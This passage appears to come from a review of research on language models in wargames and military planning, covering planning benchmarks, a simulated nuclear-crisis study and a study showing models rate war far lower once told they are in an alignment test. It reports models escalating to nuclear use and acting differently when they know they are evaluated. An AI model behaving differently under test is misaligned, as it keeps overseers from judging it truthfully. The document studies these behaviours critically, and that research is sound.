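Other projects use purpose-built wargames and simulations. *WGSR-Bench* (2025) contains 1,208 questions based on wargames and reports how a language-model agent played 13 scenarios. The agent won an average of 22% of its games against the demonstration program for the red side and 59% against the one for the blue side. *IFPV* (2026) uses language models to write operational plans and a detailed simulation to check them. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) proposes a design for a system that would do the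 same kind of work as COA-GPT.

*WARBENCH* (2026) argues that the usual scores for such systems, based on enemy casualties or captured ground, can reward attrition, and that tests should also cover the legal and ethical limits on force. COA-GPT's score has this weakness because it counts only crossings and losses.

### AdvPlan-Bench: testing a plan against its replies

A plan that beats a passive enemy may fail against one that responds. Kapanova, Kanhai and colleagues (2026), in *AdvPlan-Bench*, built a benchmark around this problem. It has 150 invented scenarios of five kinds, including air-defence suppression and humanitarian evacuation. Each plan is a chain of actions with a quality score,

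q = 0.5e − 0.3c − 0.2r,

where e is effectiveness, c is cost and r is risk. Blue's plan stays fixed while Red generates one or more plans in reply. Blue's advantage is

(q_Blue − q_Red + 2)/4,

so 0.5 means that the two plans are equally good.

When Red chose the best of eight plans instead of using a single one, Blue's advantage fell from 0.518 to 0.486, and its win rate in a simple combat simulation fell from 90% to 82%. Kapanova and colleagues conclude that testing a plan against several replies can change how strong it appears.

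The principle is sound, but this experiment barely tests it. Red chooses the plan with the highest quality score regardless of what Blue does, so it isn't looking for a weakness in Blue's plan. The best of eight sampled plans will usually outscore a single one. Red's average score rose from 0.163 to 0.288, which accounts for essentially all of the fall in Blue's advantage.

Kapanova and colleagues also did not use a live language model. They used a fixed program in its place to check that the software could handle a model's output format. They acknowledge that their scenarios come from templates, that their scoring may not match expert judgement, and that the results are not evidence about real-world decisions.

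*Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues, 2026) presents a smaller version in openly military terms, with 50 scenarios and a scoring guide inspired by a US Army field manual. It doesn't evaluate a language model either. Both benchmarks would be more useful with a live model on each side and a Red player that reads Blue's plan and looks for ways to defeat it.

### Ability and willingness

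These games measure a model's ability to plan a war better than its willingness to start or escalate one, because the rules allow attacks and nobody is harmed. Ability and willingness are separate, so a poor planner might go ahead with a war that a skilled one might refuse. The model that levelled Toulouse with nuclear weapons in Civilization VI showed that it could complete a long project, but its choice to do so is weak evidence of what it would do outside a game.

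*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) studied willingness more directly. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. The countries loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, and each leader had a written personality. Twelve games had a deadline, and the other nine could run for up to 40 turns.

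Each turn has four steps:

1. Each model assesses the situation, its opponent's credibility and its own judgement.
2. It predicts the opponent's next action.
3. It announces an intended action and privately chooses a real one, which may be different.
4. Both actions take effect at once. The side that escalated further gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead ends the game.

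The models choose from 30 options, described only in words, that range from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Actions at the nuclear level have a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally escalating by one to three steps, and only the side that took the action knows the escalation wasn't deliberate.

| Model | Won–lost, no deadline | Won–lost, with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
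|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 86% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 64% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 79% | 7% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. The models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose less extreme nuclear actions that the accident rule escalated.

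GPT-5.2 lost every game against the other models when there was no deadline, but won six of eight when there was one. A difference that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne acknowledges that the study can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

The rules make it hard to tell whether a model escalates in order to win or because it is inclined to escalate anyway. A side that concedes loses territory unless its opponent concedes at least as much, so a model playing only to win would also have a reason to escalate. Payne suggests that training may have left the models able to escalate but not to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. Running the same crises under rules that sometimes reward restraint would help test these explanations.

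Payne's other stated limitations are the small number of games, the narrow range of scenarios and the short life of each model generation. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) adds that the scenarios were extreme and the models weren't the companies' top versions.

The game tests little planning because players have no economy to run and no units to move. It does give some evidence of how well models read an opponent. On turn 11 of one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory and took GPT-5.2's failure to follow through on a nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then escalated to a strategic nuclear threat and won.

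Adding a single sentence to a prompt can change how willing a model appears to order a war. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 recent models to rate their willingness to order a full-scale war from 0 to 100. The prompts varied the chance of success, domestic support, civilian and military casualties, and economic cost. The average rating was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when the prompt began with a statement that this was a test of the model's alignment with human values. All 20 models gave lower ratings, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's average dropped from 26.8 to 0.06.

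The sentence also changed which factor influenced the models most. Without it, the chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models, but with it, civilian casualties had the largest influence on 12. A low rating in an announced safety test is therefore poor evidence of how a model would answer elsewhere.

Chupilkin's result is also a reason to be cautious about Payne's figures. Payne's prompts gave the models a leader's personality and, in some scenarios, a warning that the opportunity might not come again. Different wording might have produced much more or much less escalation.

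### What result should raise concern?

The worrying result would be a model beating expert human players in a full-length war game with unfamiliar rules and a minimal scaffold. Unfamiliar rules would make memorised strategies less useful, and a minimal scaffold would contain no strategy from its designers. Expert opponents would exploit habits that a rule-based AI would not. AlphaStar beat strong players, but only after long training on a single game.

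For such a test, organisers could write a new game with production, supply, hidden information and negotiation, and give both sides the rulebook a day in advance. The scaffold would only translate the model's orders and store its notes. The rulebook could leave out some facts, such as how well a new weapon works, for both sides to discover. The human players should face the model repeatedly so they can look for its weaknesses. Winning 15 of 20 games would be enough to show that the model wins more than half in the long run.

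Published results fall well short of this. In Beyond All Reason, people still do far better than the best model tested, and GPT-6 Astra's StarSkirmish bots lost nearly all their games against the strongest human-written bots. An earlier warning sign would be a model that keeps winning after researchers remove the strategic advice from its prompt and change the costs of its units.

Low scores for models playing alone are only partly reassuring, because a military could use a model to assist human planners. COA-GPT drafted plans in seconds, and a person then corrected them. People could supply the memory and judgement that a model lacks, so a model that can't win at Civilization might still help a staff plan faster or better. Researchers could test this by giving a model to some teams of officers but not others and comparing their results in an exercise that lasts for weeks.
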